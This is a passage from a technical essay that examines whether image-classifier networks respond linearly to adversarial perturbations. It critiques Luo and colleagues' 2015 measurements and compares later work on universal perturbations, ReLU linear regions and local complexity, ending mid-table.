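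The current limits on perturbation size come from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which tests ImageNet networks at 4/255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of the ranked networks, including 30 for ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also uses 4/255 for ImageNet. A Sign perturbation of 5.3/255 is about a third larger than this limit, and one of 15/255 is almost four times as large.

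The gap is much wider for BFGS. If the ratio between its two visibility thresholds is typical, a BFGS perturbation with an L1 norm per pixel of 5.3 changes some inputs by about 35 levels. That is nearly nine times the current L-infinity limit, even though the average change is only slightly above 4.

Comparing L1 limits takes more care, because researchers now usually state them as a total for the whole image. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness testing, uses totals from 1 to 10 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a total of 10 is an average change of about 0.0033 per input, or 0.8 of a brightness level. Luo's average of 5.3 levels is more than six times that. For a 224 × 224 photograph, it gives a total of about 3,130, which is much larger than 10 mainly because the photograph has 49 times as many inputs as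 a CIFAR-10 image.

### Accuracy as the perturbation grows

Luo and colleagues also measured accuracy with every photograph's perturbation scaled to the same norm. The table gives top-5 accuracies at a norm of 5.3, with each perturbation computed on the network being tested.

| Network | No perturbation | BFGS, L1 per pixel 5.3 | Sign, L-infinity 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 11.7% | 8.6% |
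| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 16.2% | 17.9% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 14.8% | 12.4% |

By comparison, the 30 specially trained ImageNet networks in Bunzel's survey kept an average accuracy of 46.7% at 4/255 against a combination of four attacks, under the stricter top-1 rule. Luo's networks had no special training, and an attack using a single gradient defeated them on most photographs.

Luo and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 10% to 20% at a norm of about 15, where perturbations start to become visible. This is nearly the same as the range at 5.3, which suggests that the curves had almost levelled off by 5.3 or that the figures for 15 are imprecise readings of a graph. The researchers concluded that some images have no imperceptible adversarial perturbation, but the evidence shows only that these two algorithms did not find one. The line search tried a single pattern per algorithm, and a better optimiser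 might have found a fainter adversarial perturbation.

They also considered the drop in accuracy at larger perturbation sizes consistent with the linear explanation. This is weak evidence because the design of the experiment almost guarantees the drop. For each photograph, the line search finds a perturbation size that causes misclassification. As the common norm increases, it exceeds this size for more photographs, so accuracy drops unless many of them are classified correctly again at larger sizes.

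If a network responds linearly, a photograph that it classified correctly at first and then misclassified should stay misclassified as the perturbation grows. Average accuracy can't test this stronger prediction, because it can fall even when some photographs recover. Suppose a network classifies 50 of 100 photographs correctly at one norm. At twice that norm, it gets 30 of those 50 wrong but 10 of the other 50 right again. Accuracy falls from 50% to 30%, as expected, even though 10 photographs have recovered. Counting the recoveries would have been a much better test and would have needed no extra runs of the network.

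The errors at the largest perturbation sizes also have a simpler explanation. Luo and colleagues noted that a strong perturbation starts to cover parts of the object. Any classifier will then make mistakes, whether or not its scores are linear.

Luo and colleagues also tested each network on perturbations computed for the other two. For perturbations up to the size at which they become visible, accuracy stayed between 40% and 60% even in the worst case. The perturbations lowered accuracy much less on these networks than on the one they were computed for. The researchers contrasted this with the stronger transfer that Szegedy and colleagues had found on MNIST, and suggested that networks trained on ImageNet differ more from one another.

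Transfer between the ImageNet networks was weaker than the best MNIST result, but not unusually weak. Szegedy's perturbations, enlarged to about 1.7 times their original size, caused an error rate of 98% in one other MNIST network but only 43% in another. Luo's perturbations, at a norm of 15, caused error rates of 40% to 60%, far below the first figure and about level with the second. For most of Luo's photographs this was a greater enlargement than Szegedy's, since the minimum norm, e*, was at most 5.3 and 15 is at least 2.8 times that.

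### What a repetition would have to settle

Luo and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted the average training image from e before computing f(e), the score of the perturbation alone. This is the biggest gap in their description. Caffe's instructions for its ImageNet model require users to subtract that average from each input. OpenVINO lists the averages for the three colours as 104, 117 and 123 brightness levels.

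If they did, the network received values close to −104, −117 and −123, which represent an almost black picture with a faint pattern on top. If they passed e directly, the network received values close to zero, which represent an almost uniform grey. A perturbation with an average size of 5 to 15 is small compared with the averages, so f(e) might depend more on this choice than on the perturbation. Someone repeating the experiment should run both versions and record f(0) for each.

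It is also unclear how the researchers handled pixel values outside the range of 0 to 255. For example, adding 15 levels to a pixel at 250 gives 265. L-BFGS kept the altered image within the range during the optimisation, but the later rescaling could push pixels beyond it. If the researchers cut values above 255 back to 255, the altered images no longer lay on a straight line from x, and some of the bending in the score would come from the cutting. They do not seem to have rounded the pixel values, since a Sign perturbation of 5.3 requires changes of a fraction of a level. They also do not say which version of VGG they used, which matters because the best-known versions differ in depth, with 16 and 19 layers.

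The paper apparently never passed peer review. Luo and colleagues posted it in November 2015 and revised it in January 2016, with a heading that marked it as under review for the 2016 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The paper does not appear in ICLR's *Accepted Papers (Conference Track)*. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, where several of the researchers worked, issued it as a technical memo on 19 January 2016. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists the paper only as a preprint.

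Luo and colleagues also word their main claim differently between versions. On their project page, they state that a network acts non-linearly outside the regions containing recognised objects. In the revised paper, they say only that it may, and that they have not tested objects the network fails to detect.

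## How large were the deviations, and why does f(e) fail to predict the change?

Luo and colleagues reported that f(e), the score for the perturbation alone, was "completely unrelated" to f(x + e) − f(x), the change in score when the perturbation was added to the photograph. For small perturbations, that change was almost linear. They explained both results by saying that the photograph determines which ReLUs are on when the perturbation is added to it, but not when the perturbation is the only input. This is plausible, but the errors they measured can't confirm it because they also include other effects.

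The response to a perturbation alone is sometimes informative. A 2020 study of perturbations designed to work on many photographs found that the scores for an altered photograph often resembled those for the perturbation alone.

### The curves and the histograms

Luo and colleagues plotted f(e) and the change in score for four photographs, one with BFGS perturbations only and three with both BFGS and Sign. As the perturbation grew, the score changed at a steady rate at first and then more slowly.

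Luo and colleagues then plotted the additivity error and the chord error at e* as cumulative histograms, which show how many photographs had an error below each size. For all three networks and both kinds of perturbation, they found that the chord errors were much smaller than the additivity errors. They published no table or typical values, so the ratio between the two is unknown.

The histograms show that f(e) predicts the change badly, but the two could still be related. If f(e) were always exactly a tenth of the change, it would predict −1 for a change of −10, an error of 9, yet multiplying it by ten would give the exact change. To show that the two are "completely unrelated", the researchers would have needed to correlate them across photographs, but the evidence they published for this claim is a handful of curves.

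Small chord errors suggest that for most photographs the first and second e* changed the score by similar amounts, and that any strong flattening of the curves came after 2e*.

### Why the perturbation acts differently on its own

A ReLU passes on a change in its input only while it is on. Luo and colleagues argued that a recognised object switches on many ReLUs, and that a perturbation added to the object acts through them roughly linearly. Larger perturbations switch more of these units off, which flattens the curve. When the network receives e alone, no object switches the units on, so f(e) is "not computed in the linear region".

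The first part of this argument is sound, but the last step needs correcting. A ReLU that is off also responds linearly, because its output stays at zero. The score bends only when a unit switches on or off. In a ReLU network without biases, for instance, the curve of f(e) would be straight but could still have the wrong slope.

The better explanation is that the photograph and the perturbation alone switch on different ReLUs, so the network applies different weights to each. BFGS and Sign both search for a perturbation that lowers this photograph's score, so they align it with the weights that apply near the photograph, but nothing in either method aligns it with the weights that apply near a blank image.

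With so many inputs, a perturbation that isn't aligned with the weights has little effect on the score. If the weights near the blank image were about as large as those near the photograph but unrelated to them, f(e) would stay close to f(0) even if the perturbation greatly changed the photograph's score.

Luo and colleagues proposed this mechanism without recording which ReLUs were on. They could have counted how many units changed state between x and x + e, and how many differed between x + e and e alone. The gradient g gives a more direct test. The product g · e is the change e would cause if it acted only through the units that are on for the photograph. If g · e is close to the true change and f(e) − f(0) is not, the explanation holds for that photograph.

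### What the additivity error mixes together

Adding and subtracting g · e and f(0) splits the additivity error into three parts:

f(x + e) − f(x) − f(e) = [f(x + e) − f(x) − g · e] + [g · e − (f(e) − f(0))] − f(0).

The first bracket measures how much the score bends near the photograph, and its absolute value is the tangent error. The second bracket is the difference between the effect predicted for the photograph and the actual effect on a blank image. The last term is the offset, which is the score of the blank image. In the two-pixel network described earlier, with e = (−0.5, 0.5), the parts are 0, −1.5 and −0.5, which add up to −2.0, so the offset accounts for a quarter of the error.

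Only the second part is evidence that the perturbation acts through different units. Luo and colleagues reported the size of the total, so we can't tell from their histograms how much each part contributed.

The offset can also make the error smaller. Suppose a perturbation lowers a photograph's score by 10 but has no effect on a blank image. The additivity error is then 15 if f(0) is 5, but only 5 if f(0) is −5. The offset differs between classes, so it may have increased the error for some photographs and reduced it for others.

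The chord also has more information to work with than f(e), as the table shows.

| Prediction of the change at e* | What it requires |
|---|---|
| f(e*) | The score of the perturbation alone |
| f(e*) − f(0) | The same, plus the score of a blank image |
| Zero | Nothing |
| g · e* | The gradient at the photograph |
| Half of f(x + 2e*) − f(x) | The scores of the photograph and of the photograph with twice the perturbation |

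The last prediction, the chord, is the only one that uses the score of an altered photograph, and that photograph lies beyond the point being predicted.

This advantage alone could let the chord beat f(e*) by a factor of 2, even without linearity. Suppose that f(e*) is zero, so the additivity error equals the whole change caused by the first e*. Suppose also that the second e* has no effect, so the curve is far from straight. The chord error is then half the change caused by the first e*.

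For the chord to beat f(e*) by a factor of 10 under the same assumption, the effects of the two steps must differ by no more than 20%, and for a factor of 100, by no more than 2%. The chord's extra information therefore can't produce gaps that wide by itself. They would require either steps with nearly equal effects or an f(e*) so inaccurate that predicting no change would have been better, perhaps because of the offset. We can't distinguish these explanations without f(0) and a scale for the errors. Equal effects also don't guarantee a straight line, because an S-shaped curve can produce them too.

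A fairer test would report three errors for each photograph, each divided by the size of the change: the tangent error, the error of f(e) − f(0), and the chord error. It could also draw a line through the scores at x and x + e*/2 and extend it to x + e*. This line is fitted to the photograph too, but it doesn't use any score at or beyond the point being predicted.

Another useful check would be to replace the blank image with a second photograph, y, and measure f(y + e) − f(y). A blank image looks nothing like the photographs in ImageNet, so f(e) might fail to predict the change only because the blank image is so unusual. If the effect of e also disappeared on other photographs, that would show that the effect depends on the photograph e was made for.

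### Perturbations made for many photographs

Some perturbations keep their effect from one photograph to the next. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, define a universal perturbation as one that can change a network's answer on any input with high probability. Luo and colleagues used image-specific perturbations, each computed for a single photograph.

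*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes an algorithm for finding universal perturbations and attributes their existence to correlations between different parts of the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the network's answer changes. If the boundary has a similar orientation near many photographs, one perturbation can push many of them across it. The gradients, which act as local weights, differ between photographs but share some directions.

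Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, ran a network on the image, the perturbation and their sum, as Luo and colleagues did. They kept the scores of all 1,000 classes, not just the true class, and compared the three lists of scores using the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is the covariance of two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. When one list is plotted against the other, the coefficient is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

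The universal perturbations changed no input by more than 10 of the 255 brightness levels. This is below the level of 15 at which Luo and colleagues found Sign perturbations slightly visible, but two and a half times the usual limit for ImageNet today. Some of the universal perturbations were targeted, meaning they pushed images towards a chosen class. Zhang and colleagues made the image-specific perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit.

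Zhang and colleagues used one photograph and VGG19, a 19-layer network, for most of their main analysis. The *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) adds another photograph for VGG19, one for ResNet152 (a 152-layer network) and one for AlexNet. The table gives these results. The first number in each cell is the correlation between the sum's scores and the photograph's, and the second is the correlation between the sum's scores and the perturbation's.

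| Added to the photograph | VGG19, lorikeet | ResNet152, space shuttle | AlexNet, water tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Image-specific, targeted | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Image-specific, untargeted | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

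The targeted universal perturbations nearly erased the photograph's pattern of scores. VGG19 classified the altered photograph of a lorikeet, a small parrot, as a sea lion with a probability that rounds to 100%. Its scores for the perturbation alone had a correlation of 0.95 with its scores for the altered photograph. Zhang and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that "images behave like noise to them".

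The untargeted image-specific perturbations are the most similar to those Luo and colleagues used, and the results for them match the 2015 result. Scores for the perturbation alone had almost no correlation with scores for the altered photograph. Zhang and colleagues suggested that such a perturbation forms recognisable features only in combination with its image. This is compatible with the ReLU explanation, since the perturbation can rely on units that the photograph has already switched on, whereas a universal perturbation has to work with whatever units each new photograph switches on.

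These results are for single photographs, and a universal perturbation doesn't always determine the classification. When Zhang and colleagues added a perturbation aimed at "sea lion" to a photograph of a pineapple, VGG19 still classified it as "pineapple". The correlations were 0.85 with the photograph and 0.28 with the perturbation. A universal perturbation with this target made VGG19 misclassify 92.8% of the test images and classify 74.8% as "sea lion".

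### Correlation is weaker than additivity

Correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores or on any constant added to all of them. If each score of the sum were three times the perturbation's score, plus 7, the correlation would be 1, but additivity would fail badly. The scales do differ in the VGG19 plots for the targeted universal perturbation, where the axis for the altered lorikeet's scores runs to about 150 and the axis for the perturbation alone has no mark above 50.

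We also can't tell much about any single class from the correlation. After the untargeted image-specific attack, the altered lorikeet's scores still had a 0.95 correlation with the originals, but the top answer had changed to "macaw", another parrot. Luo and colleagues tested only the true class's score, which is one of the 1,000 in this correlation.

Zhang's numbers nevertheless allow a rough test of additivity. Zhang reports that the scores of the two separate inputs are always nearly uncorrelated with each other. Suppose that is right, and correlate each set of scores with the scores of the summed input. If the summed input's scores were exactly the two sets added together, the squares of these two correlations would add up to about 1. A total below 1 is roughly the share of the variation in the summed input's scores that the two sets can account for, even if each is rescaled first.

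The total is 0.91 on VGG19 and 0.84 on ResNet152 for the targeted universal perturbations, 0.73 and 0.58 for the untargeted ones, and only 0.45 and 0.51 for the targeted image-specific ones. In that last case, about half of the variation comes from neither input alone. Additivity therefore fails even where the perturbation dominates, although the deviation is smaller there.

A high total doesn't establish that the scores are additive. The untargeted image-specific perturbations reach 0.90 on both networks, almost entirely because the altered photograph's scores still resemble those of the original. But for the lorikeet, the axis for the perturbation's scores alone extends to at least 50, while the axis for the altered photograph's scores stops at about 25. If the scores were additive, peaks that high should have appeared for the altered photograph too. So the perturbation had a strong effect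 by itself, but the network responded quite differently when it was added to the photograph.

AlexNet's results should be read with more caution. With Gaussian noise, its squared correlations add up to 1.16, which is possible only if the photograph's scores and the noise's scores have a correlation of at least about 0.19. Noise has nothing in common with a water tower, so the shared pattern probably comes from the network itself, for example from biases that favour the same classes whatever the input. The correlation of 0.62 for AlexNet's untargeted universal perturbation is therefore less impressive than it looks, since plain noise reached 0.56.

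Zhang and colleagues also tested a much larger sample on VGG19 by adding together 1,000 random pairs of photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the two photographs. The higher of the two correlations averaged 0.74 and the lower 0.27, and in 96% of these pairs the network chose the class of the photograph with the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, the network gave the sum a class that it had given to neither photograph, and the higher and lower correlations averaged 0.63 and 0.33.

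The reported averages and standard deviations imply that the squared correlations add up to about 0.68 in the first group and 0.56 in the second. Both inputs were ordinary photographs this time, so the lack of a recognisable object can't be the only reason additivity fails. But adding a whole photograph is a huge change, so this result isn't evidence for or against local linearity.

A test closer to Luo's would correlate the perturbation's scores with the change in the photograph's scores, not with the scores of the photograph and perturbation added together. Zhang and colleagues did not report that correlation. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) adopts their correlation measure, but uses it to compare the scores of different universal perturbations.

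One of Zhang's side experiments shows how misleading the response to a perturbation alone can be. The researchers computed a universal perturbation for "sea lion" using plain white images instead of photographs. VGG19 gave "sea lion" the highest score when it received this perturbation by itself, but answered "sea lion" for only 0.1% of real photographs with the perturbation added. Perturbations computed on varied photographs did far better, even when the photographs came from a different collection. On VGG16, the 16-layer version, the success rate was 0.7% with 10 photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, 53.1% with 100 and 81.7% with 1,000.

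## Is the linear behaviour confined to recognised objects?

Luo and colleagues suspected that the linear behaviour might be confined to recognised objects. Their Hypothesis 1 is that a convolutional network responds locally linearly to changes in the parts of an image that contain an object it recognises. It may respond non-linearly to changes elsewhere, so a linear response there would not contradict the hypothesis.

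"Anywhere else" can mean other pixels of the same photograph, such as the grass around a whippet, or other images, such as noise, a perturbation on its own, or a photograph that the network gets wrong. Luo and colleagues studied the surrounding pixels with a masking experiment. For other images, their only evidence was that f(e) failed to predict the change in score, which could have several causes besides non-linearity.

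### Erasing part of the perturbation

In the masking experiment, Luo and colleagues computed a perturbation for the whole photograph, then set it to zero either outside the annotated box around the object, to keep only the object part, or inside the box, to keep only the background part. They added what remained to the photograph and measured top-5 accuracy at a range of perturbation sizes, for both BFGS and Sign and for all three networks.

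The object part lowered accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation did. The background part left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the object part did. This gap was clear even for perturbations too faint to see.

If the network is a single weighted sum, an adversarial perturbation only has to make w · e large enough to outweigh w · x, and it could use pixels anywhere in the picture. It is therefore puzzling that the perturbations follow the object. Luo and colleagues considered the possibility that BFGS and Sign can lower the score more easily by changing the object, and that a different search would find perturbations that work in the background. They wrote that this needed checking, and used the additivity and chord measurements to try to settle it. But those measurements used the whole perturbation, so they can't show whether the response to the background part is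 any less linear.

The masking result is evidence against a single w, because the weights must differ between photographs if the sensitive pixels move with the object. But the result needs a control. People often put their subject near the middle of a photograph, so a fixed w with large weights there would also make the pixels inside the boxes matter more than those outside. Masking each perturbation with the box from a different photograph would show how much of the gap depends on where the object is.

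Another experiment by Luo and colleagues gives better evidence that the weights depend on the image. They cropped the altered photographs to the object's box and enlarged the crop to fill the network's input. With the minimum BFGS perturbation, AlexNet's accuracy was 0.5% before the crop and 78.0% after it, almost the same as the 78.4% for unaltered photographs. The perturbation still covered the object, but it had moved to different inputs and changed scale. It therefore has to line up with the weights pixel by pixel, not just cover the object. Some of the recovery may come from the resizing, which can blur a fine pattern.

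### A weak response can still be linear

The background part of a perturbation can have a small effect even if the classifier is exactly linear near the photograph. If the perturbation e is the sum of an object part e1 and a background part e2, a linear score with gradient g changes by g · e1 + g · e2. The second term is small when the background pixels have small weights in g. Even a completely flat response would be linear, with weights of zero.

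Small background weights would also explain where the BFGS perturbations lie. BFGS penalises the L1 norm, and lowering a linear score with the smallest L1 norm means changing the inputs with the largest weights first, as far as the pixel limits allow. If those inputs are on the object, the perturbation is concentrated there.

Sign gives a more even comparison because it changes every input by the same amount. An ImageNet object typically covers 35.8% of the picture, so the object mask usually keeps the smaller share of a Sign perturbation. If this share still caused 80% of the fall in the score, the average absolute weight in a linear network would be about seven times as large inside the box as outside it. A difference that large would not be surprising in a network trained to name the object.

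A linear classifier could also produce a gap of 40 points in accuracy. Suppose that AlexNet's scores are linear and that, for every photograph, the object part of the perturbation causes 80% of the fall in the true class's lead over its rivals and the background part causes 20%. If we scale the whole perturbation to a norm of 5.3 and then mask it, the object part causes as many errors as the whole perturbation would at a norm of 4.24, and the background part as many as it would at 1.06. Under BFGS, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 11.7% between norms of 0 and 5.3, so a difference of 40 points between 1.06 and 4.24 would not be surprising.

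This calculation assumes that the norm describes the perturbation before masking. The supplement to the 2015 paper refers to the norm of the perturbation "inside the mask", which could also mean the part that remains after masking. In that case, Luo and colleagues enlarged the faint background part of each BFGS perturbation to match the object part, and its weak effect would be more striking, though still compatible with small weights.

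BFGS also biases the comparison against the background, because it searches for a perturbation of the whole image and need not change the background further once changes to the object are enough. Measuring how vulnerable the background is would require restricting the search to pixels outside the box from the start. This matters less for Sign, which already moves every background pixel in the direction given by the gradient.

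### Measuring the two parts separately

Luo and colleagues could have tested the hypothesis within a photograph by measuring the response to each part. If the score is locally linear, the separate effects of e1 and e2 add up to their joint effect:

f(x + e1 + e2) − f(x) = [f(x + e1) − f(x)] + [f(x + e2) − f(x)].

Unlike the equation f(x + e) = f(x) + f(e), this one never needs the score of a perturbation on its own. Every input is a slightly altered version of the photograph, and any constant in the score cancels. The left side minus the right side is the interaction between the two parts:

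I = f(x + e1 + e2) − f(x + e1) − f(x + e2) + f(x).

An interaction can arise when the same unit receives signals from both the object and the background. Take a unit with the output ReLU(x1 + x2), where x1 is an object pixel, x2 is a background pixel, and both equal 1, so the output is 2. Lowering either pixel or both by 2 reduces the output to 0. The separate changes add up to −4, but the joint change is only −2, so I = 2. Either part of the perturbation alone does as much damage as the whole, so we cannot use masking to determine how much of the damage each part causes.

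However, an interaction of zero does not establish linearity. The two-pixel network used earlier, f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2 − 1) + 0.5, is a counterexample if we treat x1 as the object and x2 as the background, and add (−2.5, 2.5) to x = (3, 2).

| Added to x | Score | Change | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Object part, (−2.5, 0) | −0.5 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
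| Background part, (0, 2.5) | 1.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Both parts | −3.0 | −6.5 | −7.5 |

The separate changes of −4.0 and −2.5 add up to −6.5, so the interaction is zero. But the score is nonlinear in the object part and perfectly linear in the background part, the opposite of what we would expect under Hypothesis 1.

A proper test therefore needs the gradient's error for e1 alone, its error for e2 alone, and the interaction. With their signs kept, these three numbers always add up to the gradient's error for the whole perturbation:

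f(x + e) − f(x) − g · e = [f(x + e1) − f(x) − g · e1] + [f(x + e2) − f(x) − g · e2] + I.

In the table, this reads 1.0 = 1.0 + 0 + 0. The errors for e1 and e2 should also be divided by the change that each part causes. Otherwise, the background could look more linear than the object just because perturbing it causes little change. All this takes only four runs of the network and one gradient per photograph.

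### Recognised images compared with other images

To find out whether networks are more linear around images they recognise, we need to compare those images with others. The 2015 histograms don't allow this comparison because they include only photographs that the network classified correctly. The chord errors might be just as small for misclassified photographs or for noise.

Later researchers have made related comparisons, mostly by counting how often ReLUs switch on or off along a path or within a small neighbourhood. Each switch marks the edge of a linear piece, so fewer switches mean larger pieces and fewer places where the score's slope can change.

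Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST 128 times and averaged the results. A fully connected network has no convolutions, so every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the layer before. This one had 20 layers of 200 ReLUs. The researchers followed three kinds of closed path through the space of images:

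- an ellipse through three training images of different digits
- an ellipse through three training images of the same digit
- a random ellipse, whose points had about the same overall size as the training images but were very unlikely to resemble them

They sampled about a million points on each path. Switches were less frequent close to the training images but evenly spread along the random ellipses. Paths between training images of different digits had more switches than paths between training images of the same digit.

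This fits the idea that networks are more linear around what they recognise, but the networks had trained on these images and classified them all correctly, so the effect could come from either recognition or training on those images. The networks also had no convolutions or biases, unlike those of Luo and colleagues.

Novak and colleagues also measured how steeply the class probabilities changed with the input, and found the same dip near the training images. This is much weaker evidence about linearity, because the softmax can produce the dip by itself. They showed that if the raw scores were about equally steep everywhere, the steepness of the true class's probability p would be roughly proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so a network with perfectly linear scores would seem about 25 times less sensitive at a probability of 0.99 than at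 0.5.

The same problem affects their comparison of correctly classified and misclassified images. Novak and colleagues plotted the steepness of the probabilities at 1,000 test images from each of four collections. The steepest points were mostly misclassified. But at some misclassified images the steepness was many orders of magnitude lower than at correctly classified ones, as we would expect if the network was confidently wrong about them. The plots reflect the network's confidence more than whether its scores change linearly.

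### Where the bends go during training

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the density of switches throughout training. Around each image, they took a small step forwards and backwards along 25 random, mutually perpendicular directions, which gave 50 points. They counted the units that were on at some of these points and off at others, and called this count the local complexity. They averaged it separately over training images, test images and random points, usually about 1,000 of each.

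In most cases, local complexity around both training and test images first fell during training, then rose until the network fitted its training data. During the rise, it was sometimes higher around training images than around test images, so the bends were becoming more concentrated near the images the network was learning to recognise.

Local complexity fell again much later in training, starting after about 10,000 steps in a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Humayun and colleagues also computed the exact linear pieces on a flat slice through three training images. Late in training, the pieces around the images were large, and the bends had become concentrated along the decision boundary. Local complexity rose and fell similarly in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

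Local complexity also fell around the random points. Humayun and colleagues called this "perplexing" and suggested that the bends had moved to places that none of their samples covered. The slices support this suggestion. So late in training, the networks were more linear around images than near the decision boundary, but it is much less clear whether they were more linear around images than around noise.

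These neighbourhoods are tiny compared with an adversarial perturbation. For the CIFAR networks, each step had an L2 norm of 0.005. The weakest attack that Humayun and colleagues used changed each of an image's 3,072 input values by up to 0.03, giving an L2 norm of up to about 1.7. If both figures use the same pixel scale, the attack can move an image more than 300 times as far as a step does. However, the researchers found that local complexity developed similarly over training in larger neighbourhoods.

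Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced the late fall in local complexity with 1,000 MNIST images and defined it more exactly. They add a little random noise to every bias and calculate the expected amount of bending surface per unit of volume around an image. A unit in the network adds most to this density if it is close to switching, its input changes steeply with the image, and it can affect the output.

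Patel and Montúfar also proved that low local complexity limits the average steepness of the output around the data, with a limit that depends on the network's weights. So after the late fall in local complexity, a network may have few bends near an image simply because its output hardly changes there. A flat score is linear, but an adversarial perturbation can't change it much, and Goodfellow's explanation requires scores that are both linear and steep. They also warned that steepness and local complexity don't always fall together during training.

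Batch normalisation can prevent the late fall in local complexity. Humayun and colleagues argued that it pulls the edges of the linear pieces as close as possible to the training data. When they trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer network with batch normalisation, on the full ImageNet collection, local complexity kept rising. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the original VGG networks do not use batch normalisation, so this result may not apply to them. But it is evidence against a general rule that training leaves fewer bends near recognised images.

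Other training choices can have a similar effect. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) proves that moving units' switching surfaces closer to the data increases the number of linear pieces there, and suggests training objectives that do this.

### Bends within and between classes

The clearest comparison of networks before and after training uses medical records rather than images. In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) trained small networks to tell malignant breast tumours from benign ones, using 30 measurements of cell nuclei from each of 569 cases. They drew straight lines between pairs of cases held out of training and located every ReLU switch along each line exactly. As a control, they drew lines between random points with the same typical spread as the data. They repeated this for 10 divisions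 of the data, with 5 random starts for each. The table gives the average change in the number of switches after training.

| Ends of the line | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Both malignant | −24.1% | −27.3% |
| Both benign | −22.5% | −25.9% |
| One malignant, one benign | +18.6% | +15.5% |
| Both random | −4.3% | −9.2% |

For each type of line between real cases, the number of switches crossed changed in the same direction in all 50 runs. In the two-layer network, training reduced the number from about 46 to about 35 for a line between two malignant cases and raised it from about 71 to about 84 for a line between a malignant and a benign case. Training removed many more bends from lines within a class than from lines between random points.

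The networks classified about 97% of the held-out cases correctly, so these cases are a better stand-in for recognised images here than the training images are. But the networks in the table had at most 192 hidden units, and Özkan and Hirsch used only one dataset. They also didn't separate the few misclassified cases from the rest.

Özkan and Hirsch's theory raises a problem for comparing a photograph with a perturbation on its own. For a fully connected network with random weights, they derived that the density of switches at a point in the input space depends only on the point's distance from the all-zero input, and falls as that distance grows. In the simplest case, a network with one input t and one hidden layer, with weights and biases of equal variance, this density is proportional to 1/(1 + t²), so it is ten times higher at t = 0 than at t = 3. Humayun and colleagues also found that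 local complexity fell as they moved a neighbourhood away from zero.

A faint perturbation passed directly to a network is much closer to zero than a photograph is, so even an untrained network, which recognises nothing, could change slope more often around the perturbation than around the photograph. A fair comparison would use noise of the same overall magnitude as the photograph, as Novak and colleagues did with their random ellipses.

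The clustering of bends along decision boundaries is hard to reconcile with the small chord errors from 2015. The chord error describes the score at x + e*, just after the image has crossed a decision boundary, so it should be large if bends cluster there.

The two findings are compatible if the bends are slight or largely cancel out. We cannot determine this from switch counts, because they give a barely noticeable bend the same weight as a sharp one. Novak and colleagues pointed out that adding up the changes in the gradient would account for sharpness, but they counted switches partly because that takes less computation. A more direct check is to compare the actual response with the one predicted from the gradient. *Beyond Local Linearity* (Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski, 2026) did this for image encoders under random perturbations. Many slight bends that cancel out would barely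 affect that comparison.

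## How far from the image does the linear approximation hold?

The gradient at an image predicts the scores exactly within the linear piece that contains the image. It can remain accurate outside that piece, because a score can change slope many times and still stay close to a straight line. How far the approximation holds depends on the network and the direction of the perturbation. Researchers have measured this distance in four ways since 2019, and their conclusions seem to conflict. But only one of the four studies compared class scores with the gradient's prediction along the path to an adversarial image, and it showed the comparison only for some example images.

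### Three distances

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, worked out how the linear approximation behaves in a simplified network. It has d inputs, one hidden layer of k units and a single score, whose sign is the predicted class:

f(x) = [a1 ψ(w1 · x) + … + ak ψ(wk · x)] / √k.

Here ψ is the activation function of a unit, such as a ReLU. The weights are random and untrained. Each entry of w1 to wk is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d, and each of a1 to ak is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

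Take an input x with L2 norm √d, so that its entries are typically about 1. With high probability, the score and the norm of its gradient are both of order 1, however large d is. If ψ is smooth, moving a distance r from x changes the gradient by at most about r/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore stays nearly constant until r is comparable to √d. A step of length about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that moves the score towards zero, is enough to flip the score's sign. This step is smaller than the input's norm by a factor of about √d.

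ReLUs need a separate proof because their slope jumps. That proof requires somewhat more units than inputs, though not exponentially many, and it treats very short distances separately. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) applied the resulting three distances to trained networks.

| Distance | In the random network of Bubeck and colleagues | In trained networks, according to Melamed and colleagues |
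|---|---|---|
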